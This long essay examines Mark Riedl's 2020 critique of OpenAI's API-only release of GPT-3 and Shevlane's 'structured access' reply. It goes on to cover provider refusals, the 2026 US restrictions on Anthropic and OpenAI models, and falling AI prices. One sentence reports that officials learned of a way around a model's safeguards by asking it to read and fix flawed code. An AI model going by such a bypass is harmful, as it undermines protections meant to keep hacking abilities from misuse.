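# Mark Riedl's essay "AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3"

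## What Riedl argued and the events behind it

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published the short essay *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* in the online magazine The Gradient on September 25, 2020. He studies human-centered AI, including ethics, explainability, storytelling and computer games. In the essay, he objected to how the company OpenAI had chosen to share its newest language model, GPT-3. Outsiders could send it text and get text back, but they could not have the model itself. Riedl thought this endangered the democratization of AI, by which he meant making it possible for everyone to create AI systems.

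A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and change the model. If anyone can download them, the model is now called an open-weight model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, according to OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Models of this size need a great deal of compute, or processing power, mostly from graphics chips (GPUs). The usual way to apply a language model to a task had been fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for that task. GPT-3 could often perform a task without fine-tuning. A user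 typed an instruction and a few worked examples, and the model continued the pattern with its weights unchanged.

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI gave selected outsiders access to GPT-3 through an API, which let them send inputs to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive its outputs. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and on September 22 it announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. GeekWire reported that only Microsoft would get the code and underlying technical advances, while other companies would keep access to the API.

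### From a Medium post to The Gradient

Riedl had posted a first version on the blogging site Medium on August 25, four weeks before Microsoft announced its license, and that version already included his definition of democratization. So his original complaint was about the API. He opened the September version by contrasting Microsoft's talk of "democratizing" OpenAI's research with the exclusivity of the deal.

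The license changed very little for most people. Nobody outside OpenAI had a right to the code and the model before the deal, and the license gave that right only to Microsoft. In its notice of the deal, OpenAI described a license for Microsoft's "own products and services" and never used the word "exclusive". Microsoft could also offer GPT-3 to its customers, according to Vice's *OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft*. An exclusive license did prevent others, such as a rival cloud company, from getting the model on the same terms.

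Many people still disliked it. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI should be renamed "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington was less bothered, and thought that OpenAI had to become more commercial to compete with the corporate labs and that GPT-3 was only existing technology on a larger scale. That last point bears directly on Riedl's argument, which depends on the idea that scale is what makes AI better.

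### What Riedl meant by democratization

Microsoft and Riedl mean different things by AI democratization. Microsoft wanted its AI platform to be "available to everyone", a promise about who could be a customer. Riedl wants everyone to be able to *create* AI systems, which he says takes four things: access to powerful models, access to algorithms, access to the computing resources both require, and the ability to use them, if possible without advanced mathematics or computer science.

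A service can meet some of these conditions well and others badly. The GPT-3 API was fairly easy to use, since anyone who could write English could set it a task, and OpenAI's machines supplied the computing. In its launch notice, OpenAI also offered a kind of fine-tuning, in which users could improve results on a task by training on their own examples. But users could not get the model itself. Riedl concentrates on access to the model, because GPT-3 is ready-made, and says little about the other three conditions. Someone who weighs the four differently could see the same API as progress. OpenAI did, and gave wider access for smaller businesses as one of its reasons for building it.

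Riedl's case for wide access is practical. More researchers will try more kinds of solution, so breakthroughs should come more often. A more varied set of builders will make things of value to communities that would otherwise be overlooked, and the market will be more competitive. Riedl states these benefits without arguing for them, but they are plausible enough. Riedl also worries about malicious use by OpenAI's customers, but never considers that nobody could cut off a malicious user's access to a freely downloadable model.

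Riedl traces concern about AI democratization to a 2016 report from the Aspen Institute, most likely Bollier's *Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (2017), which records a roundtable held in August 2016. The twenty-two participants, including Riedl, already worried about democratic access to AI and about who would control it. Astro Teller of X, Alphabet's research company, thought that probably only a small group of firms would lead, but expected competition to keep them in check. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab hoped for an equivalent of Lotus 1-2-3, the spreadsheet that let small businesses do work they had once needed large accounting firms for. The GPT-3 API comes close to what Ito had in mind, but differs in a way that matters a good deal to Riedl. Lotus customers had no source code either, but they had a copy that ran on their own computers and that Lotus could not switch off.

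### How GPT-3 differed from earlier models

Before GPT-3, large firms such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Facebook and Salesforce had paid to train models and then put them online for free. Riedl's main examples are GPT-2 and BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Anyone could download either one without agreeing to terms of service and run it on one machine with one GPU. Fine-tuning BERT was fairly easy and required only a small dataset. Riedl counts even the need for one GPU as a barrier, though cloud services such as Google Colab partly removed it.

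GPT-3 was far too big to fit on a single GPU. Soon after its release, Chuan Li of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, calculated in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* that the model's 175 billion parameters, at four bytes each, fill 700 gigabytes of memory. The largest single GPU of the time held 48 gigabytes, so just holding the model would take fifteen of them. By the same calculation, GPT-2 needs 6 gigabytes.

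Riedl concludes from this that GPT-3 cannot easily be moved off the cluster on which OpenAI trained it. That is a fair description of the hardware, but it treats the model's size and OpenAI's decision not to release it as one obstacle. Many universities and companies can afford fifteen GPUs, though a hobbyist cannot. They could not run GPT-3 themselves because OpenAI did not release it. The power that Riedl fears comes from that decision, and the model's size only limits how many people would have gained from a release.

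Riedl's essay says that nobody could train GPT-3 without "hundreds of thousands of dollars" of cloud computing. This is true as a minimum, but as an estimate it is about ten times too low. Li divided the 3.14 × 10²³ operations that the training required by the 28 trillion a second that one V100 GPU could perform in theory, and got 355 years of work for a single chip. At $1.50 an hour, one training run would cost $4.6 million. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which also works from cloud rental prices, gives a similar figure of about $4.3 million, compared with $160,000 for RoBERTa Large, a 2019 Facebook model, and $3,300 for the large version of BERT.

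In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) instead count the value that the hardware loses while in use, and they include experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run. For GPT-3 this comes to about $4 million, before salaries. Hardware made up between 47% and 64% of the total for the four models they examined in this way, so GPT-3 probably cost OpenAI roughly $6 million to $9 million. The uncertainty is large, but none of these methods gives a figure as low as hundreds of thousands of dollars. Riedl's figure fits the previous generation of models. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) estimates $80,000 to $1.6 million for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2. Riedl's error understates his own case, since even fewer outsiders could have trained such a model at the actual cost.

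Riedl's complaint about replication is also about cost. Science works better when outside groups can repeat a result, but he points out that few could afford to repeat this one. Most of those that could were companies, with little incentive to do so. His one example of something close to a replication is Grover, which the Allen Institute, a well-funded non-profit, built along the lines of GPT-2. There is better evidence in OpenAI's paper, where Brown and colleagues reported that a bug in their filtering had left some benchmark test material in the training data, and that the cost of training made it "not feasible" to retrain the model. An outside laboratory was unlikely to pay for a training run just to check the results when OpenAI would not pay for a second one to fix a known fault.

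Riedl makes a smaller error when he writes that it was unclear whether OpenAI would discontinue the API. Three days earlier, OpenAI had written that the deal had "no impact on continued access", and a spokesperson told Vice that nothing would change for current or future users. Microsoft gave the same assurance in the sentence just before the one Riedl quotes. These assurances were not binding, and OpenAI could still have shut down the API whenever it liked, which is what Riedl's argument requires. OpenAI instead dropped the API's waiting list in November 2021.

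### What follows if larger models are better

Riedl's central argument is that if larger models are the way to better AI, OpenAI becomes "a gatekeeper of who can have good AI and who cannot". It could influence large parts of the economy, openly or not, because it could turn off access to its models, which nobody could do to people who had their own copy of BERT.

In September 2020 Riedl's "if" was likely to hold, but not certain. He relies on the general correlation between model size and benchmark scores, which was real. Brown and colleagues had trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with size. It rose faster when the prompt included worked examples. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, the largest model reached 71.2% with examples, ahead of models that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer from memory. It still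 did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that nobody else will offer a comparable model. If several companies sell access to equally good models, someone whom OpenAI turns away can go to a competitor. If one of those companies gives away its model's weights, there is little control left over who can use a model of that quality. Riedl mentions other very large models at Microsoft and Google, but as further examples of the same problem rather than as possible rivals.

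Riedl explains why the alarm came with GPT-3, not earlier. The systems that played the video games Dota and StarCraft were also large and unwieldy, but hardly anybody outside research had a use for them. GPT-3 looked useful for many ordinary things, so people would lose more by being shut out of it.

Riedl states outright that universities "can no longer compete" on model size. Academics could still contribute by finding new methods that work on smaller, public models, but some research goals were now out of reach without the help of a large technology firm. Riedl sees this as a loss to the public as well as to professors, because universities generally publish what they find and companies have no such incentive. As far as outsiders knew, the large firms had published their findings so far, but economic pressure might one day end that. Riedl calls GPT-3 and its exclusive license a possible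 "sign of things to come".

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights and code, but its paper gave the number of layers, the mixture of training data, the batch sizes and the learning rates. A group with enough money and engineers had much of what it needed to attempt a copy. Riedl forecast that firms would stop publishing, which would be worse than what OpenAI had done by then.

The most extreme version comes from what Riedl calls the "windfall" theory. It holds that the first company to build true artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, will dominate nearly every sector of the economy and become a single global monopoly. Riedl rejects the theory. He includes it because a company that believed it would have to cut outsiders off from all its in-house AI research, whether or not the theory is true.

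### Prices, rules and trust

Much of the rest of the essay consists of questions. In September 2020 OpenAI offered free trials and academic access but had announced that it would start charging, and Riedl asks whether academics, hobbyists, startups with no revenue yet, humanitarian non-profits and activists would then be able to pay. Activists are the most interesting case because price is not their only problem. If AI can help pro-democracy movements, a company that withholds it may harm them. And a campaign to regulate the technology industry would have to buy its tools from a company it wants to regulate.

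OpenAI was already choosing which researchers got access before it published any prices. According to its launch notice, which it updated on September 18, its academic program had tens of thousands of applicants, admitted a "very limited number", and gave priority to research on fairness and representation. That is a respectable priority, but OpenAI was the one that set it.

Riedl asks five more questions about the power OpenAI might take on or have forced on it. Some had partial answers when the essay appeared.

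1. *What principles decide who may use GPT-3 and who gets cut off?* OpenAI had published an outline. It would end access for harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns), and it reviewed each application before launch, asking how risky and open-ended it was and who would use it.
2. *Will OpenAI inspect outputs to judge whether customers use the model properly, and could it do so at scale?* OpenAI listed content filters and active monitoring among the things that make an application safer. It did not say how much of the traffic it would examine itself.
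3. *If a customer does harm with GPT-3, will OpenAI give the victims any recourse?* The precedent that Riedl offers, Amazon's attempts to stop bitcoin mining on its cloud, is a ban on a use and involves no remedy for anyone.
4. *Could the victims even tell that GPT-3 had produced the text?* Often not. In OpenAI's own test, as Li reports, people trying to detect news articles by the largest model were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.
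5. *Would a for-profit OpenAI watch what its customers build and copy the best ideas?* It would have their prompts and the outputs, so it would know what worked without having to invent anything.

Riedl compares OpenAI to Facebook and Twitter, which had become something like public services while remaining businesses. They decide what is acceptable in public discussion and whom to punish, and the ethical answer often conflicts with the profitable one. Riedl writes that OpenAI "may soon" be in the same position with AI services, which was a guess in 2020 because GPT-3 was still in a private beta. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a social network mostly disciplines individual users, whereas an API provider that cuts off a developer also takes the product away from all of that developer's customers.

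Riedl proposes no remedy in the essay. He does not call for OpenAI to publish the weights, for governments to regulate access, or for public funding of university computing. He comes closest to advice when he remarks that academics can still do valuable work on smaller public models. He ends by asking whether OpenAI is prepared to be an arbiter of ethics, whether people trust it in that role and, if they do not, how academics and practitioners can fight for democratization when some of the most important techniques are as hard to replicate as GPT-3.

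## Replies to the essay and the case for API access

OpenAI had already answered part of Riedl's complaint in its June 2020 announcement of the API, which gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing them. First, the income would pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used them, but an API might make them accessible to smaller businesses. Third, OpenAI wanted to be able to respond to misuse. Because it could not predict how people would use the models, it thought it "inherently safer" to start with a few users and add more over time than to publish models it could not withdraw.

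Only some of these arguments answer Riedl's objection. The size of the models is a good reason to offer a hosted service, but OpenAI could have offered one and also published the weights. Revenue is a better reason to keep the weights private, because anyone who had them could have sold the same service for less. But the revenue benefits OpenAI first, and it benefits the public only to the extent that the research it funds is valuable. The argument about misuse is different because it claims that the restriction itself benefits the public.

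OpenAI had taken a different approach with GPT-2, releasing it in stages in 2019, from smaller versions to larger ones. It published the full weights after it saw no significant misuse. GPT-2's record was a poor guide to GPT-3, which was far more capable, though one could take the lack of misuse as evidence that the fears were exaggerated.

A better example had appeared by March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) described how it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The description was in a comment to the NTIA, a US agency seeking views on open-weight models. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI could not see them. Being able to monitor use is a real advantage of an API, but it helped only after the hackers had started using the models, and it would not stop anyone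 who could get a similar model elsewhere.

The same comment repeats the 2020 arguments about revenue and misuse but leaves out the one about model size. It also acknowledges that open weights help academics study the insides of models and let people run models locally and adapt them, which is much of what Riedl cares about. OpenAI expected the abilities of the leading models to "eventually proliferate widely", so an API mainly delays their spread.

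Microsoft argued more simply that expanding its AI platform "democratizes AI technology". The company had used similar language for years. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 2016 Microsoft statement about taking AI "from the ivory towers" and making it "accessible to all", partly by building it into every application. Riedl sees universities as a major source of democratization, whereas Microsoft's phrase implies that AI is locked up in them. Microsoft's sense of the word is coherent but also convenient, since it lets a company democratize AI by selling more of it.

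### Structured access

*Structured Access* (2022), by Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gave the fullest defense of the API. Shevlane treated it as a general method, which he named structured access. The developer lets people use a model but controls how they do so. Some controls govern use directly. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and refuse those who want a diagnostic tool. Other controls stop people from modifying or rebuilding the model, because someone who has the weights can retrain it until the safeguards are gone.

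Shevlane's case for API access starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that people can copy and inspect, but they also do useful work when run on the right computer. A developer that publishes the file cannot enable the good uses without also enabling the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, so it didn't work as released, but users could get it working with substitute code they found online.

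Sharing a model's weights with only a few selected people is not much safer than publishing them. In 2023 Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to academics and others it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues report that the weights leaked a week later.

An API lets people use a model without receiving its weights. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could also enforce fairly fine distinctions. Shevlane gives the example of a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The chatbot's developer puts a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines to answer a question about an election, and GPT-3 will probably follow the pattern. OpenAI can see the prompts, so it could notice if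 the developer later dropped the restriction, which it could not do if it had published the weights and the developer ran the model independently.

Shevlane did not think the 2020 API was good enough. He wanted providers to let customers fine-tune models under supervision and to give researchers deeper access. He also suggested a shared repository, run by a body that would decide who may do what with each model, so that the company that built the model need not make these decisions.

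### Shevlane's reply to Riedl

Shevlane answers Riedl most directly in his Oxford doctoral thesis, also from 2022. In a footnote, he quotes Riedl's four conditions as an example of how AI researchers use "democratization" to mean that more people get the technology. He cites the earlier Medium version of the essay, so the dispute is about the API, not the exclusive deal.

Shevlane doubts that spreading AI also spreads power. AI may well empower its users, but many of them will be organizations that are already powerful, such as the police. In *Structured Access* he compares AI to handcuffs. Making handcuffs widely available does not make the power to arrest people more equal, because the law lets only some people use them. Likewise, an employee cannot simply start using an AI surveillance system to monitor the boss.

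He also points out that open release lets each person use a model as they like but gives them no say over what everyone else does with it. If democracy means making important decisions together, publishing the weights makes it harder, because nobody can enforce a decision about a model that is already on thousands of computers.

An API, by contrast, gives a democratic government something to regulate. Shevlane's example is the draft of the EU's AI Act, which placed duties on the "provider" that puts an AI system on the market. Suppose a research group publishes a language model and a company fine-tunes it for a product. The draft's rules were supposed to cover training data, most of which the group chose. But the group is not a provider, because it puts nothing into service, and the company, which is a provider, had no part in choosing that data. If the group offered the model through an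 API instead, it could limit access to researchers, or admit companies and take on a provider's duties.

API access would also make rules easier to enforce. OpenAI could see how thousands of smaller firms used GPT-3, so a regulator that wanted to stop a forbidden use, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly people, could require OpenAI to block it. Otherwise the regulator would have to search the whole market. One of the OpenAI employees Shevlane interviewed welcomed the prospect and said the company was making such decisions only because no decent rules existed.

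### How well the reply holds up

Shevlane concedes what worries Riedl most, that the API centralizes power in the lab. He calls this criticism, in a sense, "spot on". He responds that governments can direct this power, but that defense works only if they do. Otherwise the lab keeps the power, and the public has no more say than it would have had under open release. Shevlane accepts that the democratic version was "not yet realised in practice", and the US government began to limit the release of some models only in 2026.

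Which government does the regulating also matters. OpenAI is an American company, and most of the people its models affect cannot vote in American elections. An authoritarian government could use an API for its own ends just as a democratic one could, which is presumably why Shevlane limits his claim to democratic countries. The pro-democracy activists in Riedl's essay would be better off with their own copy of a model than with one that a government can order someone to switch off.

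The point about the police gives a good reason to doubt that published weights would make power more equal, but it does not show that an API would do better. A police force can pay for API access, and a large company can negotiate a license, as Microsoft did. Powerful users lose out only if the provider refuses to serve them. Shevlane says that a provider could refuse, for example, governments that want AI for political repression. Whether OpenAI would turn away a large customer is a question of trust, which Riedl raised at the end of his essay.

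Shevlane's argument also depends on Riedl's unstated premise that nobody else will offer a comparable model. If people can download one about as good, controlling the API gives a regulator little power.

In another footnote, Shevlane discusses academics who want to split the training of large models across many computers so that more people can take part. He suggests that they may be confusing the public's interests with their own interest as researchers who cannot afford to train a GPT-3. He is not writing about Riedl, but a reader could easily make the same charge against a professor who complains that universities can no longer compete. Riedl's answer is that the public benefits from universities because they publish what they find.

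The reply deals best with one of Riedl's five questions about OpenAI's power, whether a company can monitor its customers at scale. Structured access depends on such monitoring, and the case of the hackers shows that OpenAI could sometimes do it. Shevlane says that governments or independent bodies might set the principles for deciding who gets access, but not what those principles should be. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarizes a discussion of GPT-3 in which participants agreed that the API gave OpenAI more control over misuse. They were also concerned that outsiders could not see how OpenAI handled requests for access or whom it turned down.

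The reply offers less to people harmed by GPT-3. A provider that keeps records could in principle check whether its model wrote a particular text, which nobody could do for a copy on a stranger's computer. But victims would first have to suspect that GPT-3 was involved, and nothing in Shevlane's argument entitles them to compensation. Structured access increases the temptation for OpenAI to copy its customers' best ideas, because the records that help catch spammers also show which products are doing well.

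### Four meanings of democratization

Part of the disagreement is about what "democratization" means. Seger and colleagues distinguish four ways AI companies and commentators use the word. Democratizing *use* means making AI easy for many people to use. Democratizing *development* means helping more people design and build it. Democratizing *profits* means sharing the wealth that AI companies earn, for example through taxes or a pledge by firms to give away part of any extremely large profits. Democratizing *governance* means giving more people influence over how people use, build and share AI.

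Riedl's definition falls mostly under the democratization of development. He wants everyone to be able to create AI systems, and the methods Seger and colleagues list for this closely match his conditions: sharing models and code, providing computing power, teaching people and building tools that require no programming. They also list largely the same benefits as he does. Microsoft's definition falls mainly under use. The GPT-3 API did a lot to widen use but rather less to widen development, since customers could build products on the model but could not examine its internals.

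Riedl's definition leaves out governance, although much of his essay is about it. He asks who decides which uses to allow and whether people trust OpenAI to be an arbiter of ethics, which are both questions about governance. Giving everyone the weights would take those decisions away from OpenAI, but it would not let the public make them together. Shevlane's reply is strong on this point because Riedl raises the problem himself and offers no solution except wider access.

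Seger and colleagues would prefer that people say "broad accessibility" when they mean making AI available to everyone. They object to calling this "democratization" because the word implies that a democratic public would choose to make AI available, and the public might not. Democracies restrict some medicines and regulate dangerous laboratories. An AI tool for discovering drugs would directly help a fairly small number of researchers, while others could use it to find new poisons, so a public might reasonably vote to limit access to the tool and still want everyone to get the medicines. Democratic governance would then conflict with wide development, and Seger and colleagues think governance should take priority.

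This is a fair complaint about the word, but it does not refute Riedl. He defines democratization and defends it by its results, so if he used a different word, his argument would lose only the suggestion that restricting access is undemocratic.

Riedl also wrote about democratization more carefully than most people in his field, because he said what would bring it about and what it was for. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examined 506 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing that mention democracy or related words. In 213 of them the subject was democratization, which usually meant easier access or lower costs. Of these, 59% did not say what would bring it about and 75% did not say what it was for. The results do support Shevlane's claim about how AI researchers use the word, and the paper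 likewise recommends "access" for papers that do not engage with theories of democracy.

Companies can make AI governance more democratic without waiting for governments to act. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale for how much decision-making power a company or government has handed to a democratic process, such as an assembly of randomly chosen citizens. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 it asks the assembly for advice, at level 2 the assembly's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it, and from level 3 up the decision is binding. OpenAI's 2020 rules for GPT-3, as the company described them, would be at level 0.

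The AI company Anthropic later went a little further by training a research model on slightly edited principles that a roughly representative group of Americans had proposed and rated. It later used one of these principles to train a model it released, but it remained free to ignore the rest. Unlike Shevlane's approach, this one doesn't rely on regulators, but it requires a company to be willing to give up some of its power.

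Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin is more critical of both sides. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025), Rehak argues that "democratization" in practice means letting businesses use AI, not letting communities control or help design it. On this view, access without control is not democratization. Because customers rent the system while its owner keeps control, Rehak compares large AI systems to nuclear power, which only powerful organizations can run.

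Rehak agrees with Riedl that an API leaves power with its owner, but is more pessimistic about the alternative. He thinks that even giving away medium-sized models changes little, because the recipients still lack the data, labor and money to make their own. That seems too strong, because people who have the weights of a model they could not have built still have a good deal of control: they can change it and keep using it without permission. Large models also do not have to come from large companies. Seger and colleagues mention BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, which more than a thousand volunteers built in about a year. But the volunteers needed the startup Hugging Face to coordinate them and the French government to pay.

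### The essay's reception

Few people seem to have responded to Riedl's essay in print. The Gilbane Advisor, a newsletter for technology professionals, recommended it as "a great place to start" for readers who wanted to know what the Microsoft license meant, without passing judgment on the deal. Shevlane's footnote is the only scholarly discussion of the essay that is easy to trace. There may be more responses in other newsletters and in online forums, but they are hard to find.

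Several works cover the same ground as Riedl's essay but are not replies to it. Seger and colleagues do not include the essay among their paper's 72 references. They do cite Shevlane and thank him for his comments, so their paper is closer to a continuation of his argument. Ovadya and colleagues cite Riedl, but for a 2019 article on human-centered AI. In *The great Transformer* (2021), Luitse and Denkena share Riedl's concern about paid API access and exclusive licensing, and they warn of monopoly and dependence in a field divided by access to computing power. These worries were common after GPT-3, so the close resemblance is not evidence that they got them from Riedl.

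## Who can build on the strongest models, and on what terms

OpenAI's API became much easier to access soon after Riedl wrote. In 2020 OpenAI approved each user individually, but after it dropped the waiting list in November 2021, developers in any supported country could simply sign up. Shevlane counted 152 supported countries in March 2022, and China and Russia were not among them. OpenAI still keeps such a list and warns that it may block the accounts of people who use the API, or offer access to it, outside the listed countries.

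Access to the newest models has since become harder again. In April 2025, OpenAI described a check that organizations would have to pass to use some of its most advanced models, Singh reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Someone at the organization must show a government ID from a supported country, each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, and not every organization qualifies. OpenAI now tells verified customers that some models and features also require a separate review or approval.

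For most developers, access is still far more open than it was during the private beta of 2020. An ID check is a small nuisance to an ordinary company, but it matters more to the pro-democracy activists in Riedl's essay, who may live in an unsupported country or have good reasons not to give their names.

### When providers refuse

Riedl's argument depends on OpenAI using its power to refuse, because an unused power would do little harm. OpenAI began using it within a year. In April 2021 it found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that the startup Latitude had built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and it told Latitude to act. Tom Simonite reported in Wired that some players found the resulting filter so sensitive that it flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Few people would dispute a ban on sexual stories about children, but it led Latitude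 to police stories that its customers had thought were private.

OpenAI went further with Project December, a website where the game designer Jason Rohrer let people make their own GPT-3 chatbots. One man had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. According to Katyanna Quach in The Register, OpenAI wanted Rohrer to add filters and automated monitoring and to stop users from designing their own chatbots. He refused, partly because he thought the conversations should be private, and OpenAI ended his access in September 2021. Rohrer kept the site going on weaker models that he could run without OpenAI's permission.

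The closest case to Riedl's activists came in January 2024, when OpenAI suspended the startup Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group that supported him. OpenAI told The Washington Post that its rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. The ban on impersonation is easy to defend, but the ban on campaigning is broader and could also have stopped a group from using OpenAI's models to campaign for regulating the company.

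All these refusals rested on rules about misuse, but Anthropic restricted Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, for a commercial reason. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Windsurf's chief executive said that Anthropic had cut off most of the company's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that Anthropic was short of computing power. Here Anthropic acted much more like the gatekeeper Riedl described, although Windsurf had an alternative and steered its users toward Google's Gemini.

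These cases became public because the customers were well known or complained. Nobody outside the companies knows how many applicants they quietly turn down, so a handful of disputes is weak evidence of how often refusals happen or how fair the refusals are.

A provider can also take a model away from everyone. Riedl worried that OpenAI might shut down its API. It never did, but on January 4, 2024 it switched off the original GPT-3 models, after about six months' notice. Customers who had fine-tuned those models lost their versions too and had to train replacements on newer models. Most of them probably ended up with something better. But a business that relied on its old model's exact behavior could not keep that model, whereas it could have kept a copy of BERT.

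### The government as gatekeeper

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic turn off access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had drawn attention to Mythos's hacking abilities in April, and on June 2 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary" framework for testing such models. The order said that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company turned off both models for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) points out that allied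 governments also lost access.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company replied that models already on the market could do the same. This is Anthropic's account, and the government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted. Anthropic restored access on July 1 after agreeing to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reported.

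Before that dispute was over, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied, releasing the model on June 26 to only about twenty partners, each of which the government had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported on July 8 that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release, and OpenAI went ahead the next day.

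In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the result is a licensing system in all but name, and that no company could treat a government request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's motives can only be inferred, but the inference is reasonable and not only partisan. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, spoke of "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

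These events confirm half of Shevlane's case for APIs. He had argued that an API gives a government something to regulate, and the Commerce Department did reach every user of two models by writing to one company. The department could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded.

The other half of his case was that the control would be democratic, but this control was not, at least in the sense he meant. An elected government made the decisions, but without a specific law from Congress or published standards. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret, so voters could not judge its rules. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

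Few of the critics want to leave these decisions to the companies. Transformer argues that private firms should not decide alone how to deploy models that matter to national security, but objects that the White House had neither a law nor a clear threshold to act on. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries that an administration could secretly use the same power, for example to give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened. Riedl had a similar fear for activists, but about OpenAI's control over access rather than the government's.

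The restrictions were also short. Anthropic's customers lost two models for less than three weeks and kept the rest, and GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks late. A developer who could use several providers would have lost little, but a product built around Fable would have stopped working that evening, and its developer would not have known when it would work again.

### What access costs

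Riedl asked whether hobbyists, startups and non-profits could pay once OpenAI began to charge. They can for most uses. In 2021 OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (pieces of words) from the largest GPT-3 model. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Luna, a far more capable model, cost $1 per million tokens of input and $6 per million of output, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, cost five times as much as Luna.

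The cost of an answer depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price of each, and some models need many more tokens than others. In a study for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) therefore tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year, a 13-fold fall.

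Their main example is a score of 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and just under 18 months later Luna matched it for 0.04 cents a question. For a charity with 10,000 questions of that difficulty, the total would have fallen from about $3,000 to $4.

The cost in this example fell much faster than average. It fell 725-fold over the period, while the average rate of 13-fold a year would have produced a 40- to 50-fold drop. Roodman and Bye explain the general pattern by arguing that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. They found that costs fall 75-fold a year at first and only about 5-fold a year two years later, so waiting a few months saves a lot of money.

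*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other measurements, in which prices fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what people pay in practice. A business that uses AI for open-ended work pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and those costs may fall more slowly.

People at the frontier use the savings to attempt more, so they do not spend less. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. A startup with ten people working this way would owe $6 million a year, roughly the low end of what GPT-3 probably cost to train. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, so it can do this work more cheaply than any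 customer competing with it.

Few customers need to do the work of an OpenAI researcher. Last year's AI abilities cost very little, which is a better outcome than Riedl expected, but competing with the leading companies still takes a great deal of money.

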